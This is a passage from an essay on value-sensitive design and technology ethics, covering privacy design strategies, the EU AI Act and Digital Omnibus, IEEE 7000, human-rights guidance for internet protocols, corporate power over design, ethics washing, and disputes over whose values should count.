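| Hide | Keeps data, and the links between them, out of view | A messaging app encrypts each message on the sender's phone, so that the server can't read it |
| Separate | Processes data in different places | A phone stores its owner's fingerprint pattern itself, so that no central database holds everyone's |
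| Aggregate | Uses the least detailed data that will do the job | An electricity meter reports a monthly total instead of a reading every few minutes |
| Inform | Tells people about the processing | A phone shows a coloured dot while an app is using the microphone |
| Control | Gives people a say in the processing | An account page lets users correct or delete what the company holds about them |
| Enforce | Makes the organisation follow its own privacy policy | A hospital database refuses to open a record for staff who are not treating the patient |
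| Demonstrate | Lets the organisation prove that it complies | The system logs every access in a file that staff cannot alter |

The first four strategies concern the data and the other four concern how the organisation behaves. A team can combine them, as the private toll system does when it minimises data by sending only a total and separates data by leaving each driver's journeys in that driver's car. The strategies do not specify how far to apply each one, so a company could inform users in great detail about data it should never have collected. Gürses and her colleagues would presumably recommend starting with the strategy in the first row.

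Researchers have since applied the same approach to a law about market power, the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Act regulates "gatekeepers", the owners of very large platforms such as Apple's iOS and Meta's Facebook, to promote fairness and users' freedom of choice. In *Designing Value-Based Platforms*, Stiehle, Funke and colleagues (2026) went through the Act's 109 recitals, the paragraphs that explain its purpose, and marked every problem, value, "do" and "don't". They grouped the results into eight design strategies. One strategy, "Changeable Defaults", combines a requirement that users can uninstall default apps with a ban on obstructing people who want to switch.

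To find out how companies had responded to the Act, Stiehle and colleagues read about 650 pages of compliance reports from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking and Meta, and identified 15 tactics. Some tactics for the same obligation differ considerably. A gatekeeper that wants to combine a person's data from several services can build consent screens and track everyone's choices throughout its systems, or it can stop combining the data. Both may be legal, but only the second spares people another prompt. The researchers took the tactics from the companies' own accounts because nobody had established which ones satisfy the Act best. Their catalogue is therefore useful for learning what gatekeepers say they have done, but it is a poor guide to how they should comply.

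### A standard process for ethical requirements

Standards can also give companies a procedure to follow. IEEE, an engineers' association, released one such standard, IEEE 7000, in September 2021 after five years of work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The information systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann has done much to develop value-based engineering, a practical method built around the standard.

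The process begins with a concept of operations, a description of what the system will do, for whom and in what surroundings. If a city plans an online portal for permits and benefits, for example, the team lists the stakeholders, including residents who will never log in, and checks whether the idea is legally, socially and environmentally feasible. It also asks how much control the city would have over its partners, such as the company that stores the data.

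Next the team looks for values by asking questions from different ethical theories. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so the team considers who would gain or lose. Residents might save a trip to the town hall, but people without a computer might wait longer as the city closes its counters. Virtue ethics is about character, so the team asks how years of use might change people. Clerks who only process online forms might become less patient with anyone who needs help. For duty ethics, the team asks questions of principle, such as whether the city may ever refuse a benefit without giving a reason. The team also considers the ethical traditions of the place where people will use the system.

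The team then groups these effects under the values they concern, ranks the groups with senior management, and enters them in a value register. For each important value, it writes ethical value requirements, which may be technical or organisational. If the value is inclusion, one requirement could be that residents can make every application without a smartphone, and an organisational one could be that the city keeps at least one staffed counter in each district. Finally, the team analyses what might prevent the system from meeting these requirements and turns the results into system requirements for the programmers. The records should allow an auditor to trace a line in the specification back to the value behind it.

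In October 2024 Vienna announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve mein.wien, its portal for residents, and that it aimed for at least one certification under the standard. The announcement shows that a large public body sees some use in the process, but not that residents got a better portal.

Evidence of that kind is generally scarce. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, counted more than 18 frameworks for bringing values into design and noted that nobody had compared them by developing the same software in parallel. Winkler was a doctoral student of Spiekermann's at the time, not a hostile critic. Stiehle and colleagues mention a recent research review that found only two studies on how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements, the step IEEE 7000 is supposed to make routine.

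IEEE 7000 also gives only limited support to people who want to fix values in advance. Organisations that use value-based engineering promise to respect regional laws and international agreements, and even to give up an investment if they cannot resolve the ethical problems. But they are also supposed to explore the values in each context instead of relying on a general list. The standard therefore sets the procedure but leaves much of the choice of values open. Two cities could both follow it properly and rank privacy quite differently, though human rights law would at least set a minimum for both.

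### Human rights in internet protocols

Internet engineers have tried to bring human rights directly into the design of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. They publish their standards and research in numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). RFC 8280, which Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath wrote for a research group in 2017, connects rights with technical properties. For instance, freedom of expression depends partly on connectivity, resistance to censorship and support for different languages and scripts.

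Ten Oever and Cath studied RFCs, interviewed engineers, and examined how well-known protocols affect people. Every packet of data on the internet carries the addresses of its sender and recipient, so anyone along the route may be able to see who is communicating with whom. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a government can make a website hard to find by ordering a company to remove or alter the site's entry. Error code 451, which a web server can send when it withholds a page for legal reasons, is a more encouraging case. Readers learn that somebody has blocked the page, and researchers can count such blocks automatically, though the code doesn't restore the page.

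Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever updated the guidance in RFC 9620 in September 2024. Most of it consists of questions for engineers to ask about a draft. Does the protocol rely on machines in the middle of the network, where somebody could inspect or block the traffic? Can people use it in their own language? Could it help people seek a remedy for harm to their rights without harming the rights of others, especially privacy? The last question is difficult because a protocol that makes it easier to trace an abuser may also expose a dissident. RFC 9620 also recommends talking to the communities a protocol affects, as advocates of value-sensitive design would.

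Protocols are a good place for this work because engineers seldom replace them once millions of devices depend on them. But both documents are informational publications from a research group, not internet standards, and no one has to answer the questions.

### Assessing the effect on rights

The EU has made similar questions compulsory for some uses of AI. Pavlidis (2026) contrasts the 2024 AI Act with earlier EU laws on particular matters such as personal data or online content. The AI Act makes fundamental rights part of legal duties that apply to an AI system from design through use.

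One of these duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system, to carry out the assessment before they start using the system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

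A city that wanted to use AI to help decide who receives housing benefit would have to describe how the software fits into its procedures, how long and how often the software will be used, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. The city would also have to identify specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how staff will oversee the system, and set out what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products and update them if circumstances change. If the GDPR already requires the city to assess the risks to personal data, it can build on that assessment.

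By the time a city has to assess the software, the developer has usually finished it. The city can still refuse to buy it, and if cities refuse often enough, developers may start asking the same questions earlier.

Form-filling is a more serious worry. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that companies respond to privacy law with policies, training records and impact assessments, and that regulators may accept this paperwork as compliance even if the products barely protect anyone. The same could happen with the rights assessment. The European Commission has been preparing a template for it, which will save small authorities time but may also encourage them to copy each other's answers.

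The Netherlands offers a more thoughtful model. In 2021 its interior ministry published a rights assessment for algorithms, written by researchers at Utrecht University. Lawyers, programmers, managers and other staff are meant to discuss its questions together, starting with why the authority wants an algorithm. Even a routine form has some value, because a city that has declared in writing that its software poses no risk to disabled people will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the form works only if someone with the power to object reads it.

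### The Digital Omnibus

Organisations do not have to carry out these assessments yet, because the EU postponed the rules shortly before they were due to apply. The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the burden on business. The part about AI is now law, but the part about personal data is still under negotiation.

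| Subject | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring | Rules postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027; the rights assessment should start then too |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | New ban, in effect since 2 December 2026 |
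| GDPR and cookie rules | No change yet; national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament has not agreed its own |

Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). They took effect on 27 July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses that they did not suspend duties that already applied, such as the earlier bans and the rules for general-purpose models. But they did soften one existing duty, so organisations now only have to take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

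Legislators cited the lack of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. Official European standards turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests an engineer can run, and a company that follows one can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

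The case for rights, law and standards is weaker where legal protection depends on standards bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that these bodies would do much of the real rule-making, although they are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Because the standards were late, people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly will wait another 16 months for the protection of the Act's rules on such systems.

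Others think the EU has done too little to relieve companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and says the EU has only gained time. Raposo has a point about the delay, since it does not make the requirements any clearer. It is hard to judge whether they are excessive before anyone has had to meet them.

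The proposals on personal data could affect designers even more. The Commission wanted to amend the GDPR so that data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. Article 25 applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition would have reduced what designers must protect without changing the article itself. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, thought the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The national governments rejected the change and kept the present definition.

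They did support letting developers use sensitive data, such as health information, to build and run AI systems, subject to safeguards. Websites would also no longer need consent for cookies that they use to provide a service, measure their audience or keep a device secure, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). People would see fewer banners, which fits the criterion of minimal distraction that designers added to informed consent, but they would have less say over whether sites measure their visits. Rudl (2026) objects in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments want to make data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of data protection.

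Parliament needs a position before it can begin negotiations with the governments. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 amendments that members tabled on the GDPR and online privacy. In December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' group Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that work in Parliament had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Svenskt Näringsliv wants the changes to go further, so it has an interest in complaining about the pause.

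### When rights conflict

Designers who start from rights still face difficult choices, because rights conflict too. The tax office in Umbrello and van de Poel's example removed ethnicity from its data to keep its software free from bias. To test whether the software still picks out one ethnic group unfairly, the office would have to know the ethnicity of at least some taxpayers. Collecting this information would help protect taxpayers' right to equal treatment, but their right to data protection is a reason not to collect it.

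The European Union addressed this conflict in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The new law extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep the data from other organisations, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions are close to design requirements, and they protect both rights better than simply choosing one over the other would.

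The ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Under the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary. The legislators therefore confined the ban to realistic images of identifiable people and exempted images the person has agreed to. A company may still sell a general image generator that could be used to make banned images if it takes "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such misuse.

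This method of weighing rights is more disciplined than asking a project team which value it prefers, and people can challenge the result in court. But it leaves part of the decision to the team. A strict filter will refuse some harmless requests, such as those from medical illustrators, and a loose one will let some abusive images through. The company has to choose a setting before releasing the product, and may learn only afterwards whether a regulator considers it adequate.

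## The case that power decides, not design method

An engineer who builds an image filter seldom makes the final decision on how strict it will be. A manager who worries about losing customers can loosen it, and a more senior one can cancel the product. Sceptics of value-sensitive design (VSD) start their argument from this fact. They can accept that designers are skilled and well-meaning.

1. Design methods guide the people who design a system.
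2. Other people decide whether anyone builds the system, how it earns money and who may change it later.
3. Those people can refuse, overrule or reverse a design that costs them too much.
4. A value therefore survives in a system only as far as they tolerate it, however well the designers did their work.

Few people deny that owners and executives have these powers. The dispute is about how often they use them and how little a protective design has to cost before they do.

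Meta provides unusually direct evidence. Company documents described in Jeff Horwitz's reporting (Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*) projected that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to Fortune (2025), Meta banned advertisers for fraud only when it was at least 95% certain, and it capped the revenue it would give up to act against suspicious advertisements at 0.15%, or about $135 million. That limit would still have applied if a safety team had interviewed every victim and written excellent requirements. However, every blocked advertisement loses money immediately, and many other protective designs cost far less.

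### Workers who object

Designers can refuse to cooperate, but their employer may not need them. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, recounts a 2018 conversation with "Francine", who worked on user experience at a large software company. Francine and her co-workers had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families trying to cross borders. When the client asked for help with its software, she and a colleague drafted a letter of objection. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs. Francine had noticed a moral problem and spoken up, as ethics courses encourage people to do, but the company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

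Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, sees this as a general weakness of efforts that focus on individual engineers. Executives can keep engineers from seeing the full scope of a project, and engineers who protest often resign or lose their jobs. Many harms also come from business models that depend on collecting huge amounts of personal data, and no engineer can change those models alone.

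Collective protest has had more effect than Francine did. After its employees objected, Google withdrew from Project Maven, which developed software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, and then wrote ethical guidelines for AI. Green notes that several years later Google was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts. The employees changed what Google did for a time, but the company kept the power to reverse its decision.

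### Platforms and blockchains

Power over a design may also lie outside the designer's company. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, define power as the ability to bring about a design decision even against resistance. They compare platforms such as Apple's iOS, which one company controls, with blockchains, shared records of transactions that no single company controls. In both kinds of system, many organisations depend on one another.

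A platform's owner exercises power through "boundary resources", such as the programming interfaces, guidelines and approval procedures that other companies' apps depend on. For example, some iPhone apps used to read the hardware addresses of the devices a phone was connected to. They could look these up in public databases to work out roughly where the phone was, without permission to use its location. In 2017 Apple stopped all apps from reading the addresses, which protected privacy but broke apps that needed the addresses to provide network services. The makers of those apps might have found a way to protect privacy and keep them working, but Apple's decision gave them no chance to try.

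Two years later Apple let users decide case by case whether an app could have their location, and every developer who relied on location had to plan for that. In 2021 Apple also imposed its idea of privacy on other companies through the App Tracking Transparency prompt. Even governments had to work within limits set by Apple and Google when they built contact-tracing apps.

Jacobs and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is "virtually non-viable" for developers who depend on a platform like this to apply VSD meaningfully. They acknowledge that a developer can always collect less data, and the maker of a children's game still decides whether strangers can message players. Their examples support the narrower claim that the platform's owner sets the terms on which everyone else can protect a value.

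The same examples suggest that VSD could be very effective when the platform's own designers use it. A team at Apple that redesigns the location settings affects every app that uses them. How much the method can change therefore depends heavily on where the designer works.

Blockchains distribute power more widely, but they don't put designers in charge either. In 2016 an attacker took about $55 million from TheDAO, an investment fund that ran as software on the Ethereum blockchain. Entries were supposed to be permanent, but Ethereum's core developers put the community's trust above the integrity of the record and wrote an update that reversed the theft. They could not impose it, because the miners, whose computers validated transactions, decided whether to install it. Most did. A minority kept the old rules, and their version continued as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

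Even people who neither write nor run the software can influence it. Bitcoin SV split from another currency, Bitcoin Cash, after a dispute over how closely to follow Bitcoin's original ideals. In 2019 several exchanges, including Kraken and Binance, stopped trading it. Kraken said the Bitcoin SV team's behaviour conflicted with the wider community's values. The price fell substantially, which gave miners less reason to keep the system running.

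Because so many groups can block a change, they risk deadlock. Jacobs and colleagues think VSD could help by giving the groups an orderly way to negotiate and by including people who are affected but have no vote. This is plausible, but none of their cases tests it.

Jacobs and colleagues also distinguish power that people use before a design decision from power they use afterwards. An interface that withholds data rules out some designs from the start, whereas an app store can reject a finished app, and cryptocurrency miners can ignore a finished update. A team would have to watch for such power for as long as its product was in use. Jacobs and colleagues consider this too much for small teams and want regulators to share the work. They also suggest stricter duties for platforms that control the only way to distribute an app.

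### Decisions made before the design begins

Institutions often decide to have a system before they hire anyone to design it. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) consider governments that combine data from several organisations in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*. For example, a city might link transport and environmental records to run a low-emission zone. Designers could make the system delete number plates sooner, but the council decides whether to track vehicles at all and whether a computer or an official handles each case. It may make these decisions before anyone interviews a resident.

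VSD mainly deals with how people will use a system. Van de Wal and colleagues give three reasons why it offers the council little guidance. It does not commit to an ethical theory, so it does not specify when a value becomes an obligation. It relies partly on what stakeholders endorse, but their endorsement does not explain why one value should prevail over another. It also lacks a systematic way to resolve conflicts between values. Van de Poel conceded a similar gap in the case of the hen cages.

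Van de Wal and colleagues regard this as a limit of the method's scope, not a defect, and want governments to adopt explicit norms for deciding whether and how to deploy a system. They reviewed earlier literature, so their evidence does not show how often governments deploy systems they should have rejected. A design team can advise against building a system, but it has little authority to insist, and its members may lose their contract if the council follows that advice. The EU's rights assessment is stronger here because the duty falls on the institution itself.

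### Why principles work better in medicine

Many companies and governments have responded to worries about AI by publishing ethical principles. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 such initiatives. Many had adopted principles close to the classic four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because of supporting institutions that AI development lacks.

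| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and duties | Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first | Nobody has the patient's place, and companies owe their main duty to shareholders |
| History | Codes of conduct have developed over centuries, often in response to scandals | The field is young, and its members come from professions with different norms |
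| Methods | Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn principles into daily practice | Methods such as VSD exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities |
| Accountability | A negligent doctor may face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise | A professional body can expel developers, but they need no licence to go on working |

The cookie project's designers could borrow principles of consent from the Belmont Report, which followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. But they had no equivalent of the ethics committees that can stop a medical researcher who ignores those principles, so browser makers were free to ignore the project's results.

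Methods such as VSD also cost money, since somebody has to interview stakeholders and settle disagreements over what "fairness" means. Mittelstadt expects companies that value speed and profit to drop this work when it conflicts with commercial aims.

Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many medicines. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients for profit to the extent that software companies can sacrifice users. This is a fair answer, but it implies that law explains much of the difference between medicine and software. Mittelstadt accepts that principles could succeed in AI if regulation established clear duties to users, and proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. The EU has since passed the AI Act, though most of its rules on high-risk systems are still to come. Mittelstadt's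 argument therefore supports the case for stronger law better than the view that power always decides the outcome.

### Ethics washing

A company that promises to regulate itself gives politicians a reason not to pass a law. Critics call the cynical use of such promises "ethics washing", which Green defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid rules that would require real concessions. The accusation combines claims about companies' motives, the effect on lawmakers and what companies do, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

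Most of the evidence about motives is testimony. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. Metzinger was asked to propose "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Some readers objected that Ochigame had overlooked the many scholars and activists in the field who expose harm. Metzinger's account is stronger evidence because it concerns a specific change to a document. But it shows only that companies opposed certain limits, which they might have done without planning to delay legislation.

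Public language is even weaker evidence of motives. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 "ethics" and its variants appeared seven times, while "safe" or "safety" appeared 687 times. The article that used the term most was about a new compliance officer who had previously held a job with "ethics" in the title. These counts suggest that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety, but they don't show whether it takes safety seriously or only talks about it. Internal messages would be better evidence, as would lobbying papers that cited a company's ethics code as a reason to drop a bill.

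Researchers have tested whether voluntary industry schemes reduce support for regulation, though in environmental policy rather than computing. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and officials whether they wanted strict laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary schemes in which half or all of the companies in an industry promised to use 30% or 70% recycled content, and asked again. Even modest schemes reduced support for the laws in all three groups. Malhotra (2019) reports that in the team's simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without a scheme, 16% when the whole industry joined an undemanding scheme, and 4% when it joined a demanding one.

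Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that support for a law can also rise after companies announce that they will adopt the practice it requires, depending on people's politics. The two results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already promised, whereas Malhotra and his colleagues asked about stricter ones. If the same holds for software, an industry-wide ethics code could make a weak law more likely and a strong one less likely.

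*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides eight commitments from 2023 into 30 items and scores 16 companies on public evidence that they carried them out. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

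A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score may not be a result of the commitments, since the company might have done the same things without promising. The commitments included no system for checking, so the public cannot tell whether companies kept them. This is a reason for suspicion, since companies that meant to keep their promises could have agreed to an audit.

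None of this discredits ethics as a subject. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), Bietti criticises companies that hire philosophers and then give them little power over policy, but also warns against "ethics bashing", or dismissing ethics because companies misuse it. Critics of ethics washing rely on moral arguments themselves when they say a company has harmed people.

### How advocates can reply

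Leading advocates of VSD have admitted much of this. In November 2016, 41 researchers met in Leiden to decide what the field should work on next. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists the challenges they chose: power, evaluation, how to frame and rank values, adoption by industry, technology policy, emotions, intelligent algorithms, and tensions between values. Friedman and colleagues write that VSD had "not directly addressed the issue" of power, and that many projects had assumed company policy or the law would support doing the right thing.

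The researchers who wrote about industry adoption also raised the problem of decisions made before design begins. They asked whether VSD should start with a more basic ethical analysis, such as whether robots should care for elderly people.

Friedman and colleagues explain that early projects such as the cookie work aimed to prove that designers could take account of values at all. Researchers now need to know how to do this well and what difference it makes. Friedman and colleagues suggest collecting failed projects as well as successful ones, and trying VSD where ordinary design has already failed. Researchers would have to find out whether each failure was due to the method, an unskilled designer or something else.

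The field deserves credit for these admissions, but they leave the sceptics' objections unanswered. The workshop was meant to identify challenges on which researchers could make substantial progress within ten years, and that period ended in November 2026. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that a single framework for dealing with power is possible, because power takes different forms in different systems.

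Wong's more practical reply is to redesign organisations as well as products, for example by changing how companies conduct privacy reviews, performance appraisals and risk assessments. Some technology workers have used privacy assessments, which the law often requires, to raise questions about fairness. Wong also suggests making companies tell investors about the privacy risks of their software.

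Sceptics can answer that executives control most internal procedures as firmly as they control products. Francine's employer could have set up an ethics review and then ignored it. The original reply works better for procedures that executives cannot easily abolish, such as those required by law or a widely used standard. Design methods can then help people make good use of an opportunity somebody else created.

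Limited influence may also matter a great deal. Owners do not care about every decision, and many protective designs require little sacrifice from them. It is unlikely, for example, that anyone overruled UrbanSim's programmers for choosing a grid fine enough to represent walking. Designers can also change what others can demand. Once engineers have shown that a road toll that protects drivers' privacy can work, a toll company will find it harder to tell a regulator that it has no alternative.

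### What would favour each side

The sceptics' case would gain support if owners regularly removed protections that began to cost them money, or added protections only under legal or public pressure. So would it if teams trained in VSD released much the same products as untrained teams in the same company. Meta's limit on lost revenue is evidence of this kind, though from a single company.

Advocates of value-sensitive design would need to show that teams trained in it release measurably different products under the same owner, budget and laws, and that the differences survive a change of management or a bad year. A company that gave up substantial revenue because of what its designers had learned from stakeholders would be especially good evidence. App Tracking Transparency has lasted more than five years, but it does not qualify because Apple chose it and much of the cost fell on other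 companies' advertising.

Success stories from companies that volunteer to use VSD are hard to interpret, because those companies probably tolerated its aims already. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning similar teams in one company to different methods, or by following a product after a new owner takes over. Field studies can at least record who made each decision. They would be most useful if they included the designs that managers rejected, which users never see.

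## Whose values count, and by what authority

Suppose a company wants to make an app that shows parents where their teenage children are. Its designers follow value-sensitive design and interview both groups. Most parents want to see their child's location at all times, because they value safety. Most teenagers refuse, because they value privacy and independence. After the interviews, the designers know what each group considers important in life, but they still don't know what to build.

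A larger survey would not help much. If 80% of parents and 30% of teenagers favoured tracking, the designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. If they counted everyone equally, the result would depend on how many of each they had asked. If they gave priority to paying customers, they would favour the parents. Either way, they would be making a moral choice about whose values count.

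### The missing ethical theory

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits developed this objection in 2011. She imagined a website that advises patients with aneurysms (bulges in weakened blood vessels). Patients fill in a questionnaire, but they cannot see how the system reaches its advice or what other treatments exist. Suppose a survey finds that many of them fear for their autonomy. Some may not understand the system well enough to judge it. Patients may also mean different things by autonomy, since one may want an explanation and another a list of alternatives, and they may change their minds once they have used the website.

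Manders-Huits found the same difficulty in a 2002 survey by Friedman, Nissenbaum and their colleagues, in which 67% of web users raised security as a risk and 49% raised privacy. She asked whether all those users had the same idea of security, and what the difference between the two figures could mean.

Better research could deal with much of this. Interviewers can explain the system, ask people why they object, and come back a year later. But Manders-Huits's more basic objection was that even if everyone were well informed and used words in the same way, the survey would establish only what people value. A design decision needs a reason to think that people ought to hold those values, or at least that others ought to respect them. Philosophers use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for drawing conclusions about what ought to be from facts alone. Friedman and her co-authors had warned against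 this fallacy in 2006, but in the same passage they wrote that values depend on people's interests and desires within a culture. Manders-Huits took this to be a sociological account of values, not an ethical one.

Without an ethical theory, she argued, designers cannot tell a defensible value from a wish or a whim, and have no principled way to rank competing values. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* also criticises definitions of value so broad that they include morning tea, and suggests that moral values are those that override others. By this test, a teenager's dislike of the tracker's colour scheme is only a preference. The test is less useful for the main dispute, because to apply it the designers would already need to know whether privacy overrides safety.

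Defenders of the method deny that it treats values as preferences. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* holds that values are more than "mere preferences", although preferences matter in design. Few critics would disagree, but a design team still needs some way to tell values from preferences. One of the projects Manders-Huits criticized was UrbanSim, a city simulation that let residents choose the indicators they cared about. This criticism seems a little unfair, since UrbanSim was meant to inform a political argument and left the decision to elected officials, who have no counterpart at an app company.

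According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and Hendry did not base the method on one ethical theory because they thought moral debate too "rife with disagreement". Engineers who first had to settle the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians would be unable to start building. But in 2007 the philosopher Anders Albrechtslund warned that a method with no ethical commitment could serve harmful values, even those of Nazism. A team that takes indirect stakeholders seriously seems unlikely to serve such values, but the method offers no guidance for cases where the stakeholders themselves want something unjust.

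Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, compared 18 approaches by how firmly each commits designers to particular moral aims. They called an approach strong if it names specific values or an ethical theory to serve a social goal, moderate if it insists on a process such as involving users, and weak if it offers options to choose from. They classed value-sensitive design as weak and design justice, which aims to empower communities and change how design distributes harms and benefits, as strong. An approach can be rated strong even if its aims are bad, because the classification measures only commitment.

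Manders-Huits proposed "value-conscious design", in which a team would state its moral aims, name its ethical theory, and specify which people's values it will consider and how it will use their views. The team would also include a "values advocate" to question its choices. These steps would at least make the tracker company write down why it sided with parents or teenagers, so others could challenge its reasons.

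### Local values and universal ones

Manders-Huits worried that designers would defer too readily to what people happen to value. In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche had worried that designers would overlook these values. They argued that the standard list favours values that researchers already study over those that stakeholders hold. They based their solution on three case studies. Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, describe it as an inversion of the method, in which designers study people's lives first and define the values afterwards.

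They recommended interviews built around photographs, which let participants lead the conversation. A teenager who photographed an ordinary week might show the designers a friend's house where she goes when her parents argue. The designers might have labelled her concern "privacy", when she wants somewhere to go without having to explain herself. Alina Pommeranz and her colleagues later compared photo interviews with a standard questionnaire and with asking people to label photographs. The interviews produced fuller descriptions, tied more closely to people's situations, but did not reveal how values affected their decisions and trade-offs.

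Culture also affects what a value means. Kegalle and colleagues cite research on Arab couples in long-distance relationships, which found that the meanings of privacy, trust and intimacy depended heavily on cultural context. Their own example is shared e-scooters in Melbourne, which affect pedestrians who may never ride one. They advise designers to look for values on the streets where people encounter the scooters, because local habits and rules shape what riders and pedestrians expect of each other.

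Starting locally helps designers understand people, but it does not give local values any authority. In some families, a tracker would mainly be used to keep a daughter away from people her relatives disapprove of. A team that only discovers values would have to record the relatives' wish as one more value. To refuse to support it, the team needs a standard that does not depend on the family's approval.

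A belief in universal values would provide a basis for deciding whose values count. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn took a middle position, that some moral values are universal but play out differently in different cultures, so a design should support the value while leaving people room to use the design in their own way. Manders-Huits doubted that this solved anything, because cultures can agree on the word for a value and still disagree widely about what it requires. Almost every culture can endorse human dignity, but some have understood it to require equal treatment and others have given women less of it than men.

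In 2012, Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller objected on political grounds to the claim that some values are universal. They warned that people who believe this may come to see their own group as the keeper of those values and impose them on everyone else, "with sometimes tragic consequences". They did not think evidence of worldwide agreement would make the claim safe, because people have defended abuses on supposedly scientific grounds, and new evidence can overturn old findings. They wanted value-sensitive design to take no position on whether universal values exist and to let each project defend its own position. Friedman and Hendry later moved in this direction. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, they had once been certain that some values are universal, but by 2019 they wrote that the method "does not articulate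 a definitive answer".

This is more modest, but it leaves the project team to solve the problem. If designers refuse to build a hidden tracker for a market where many parents want one, they are applying a standard from outside that market, whether or not they call it universal.

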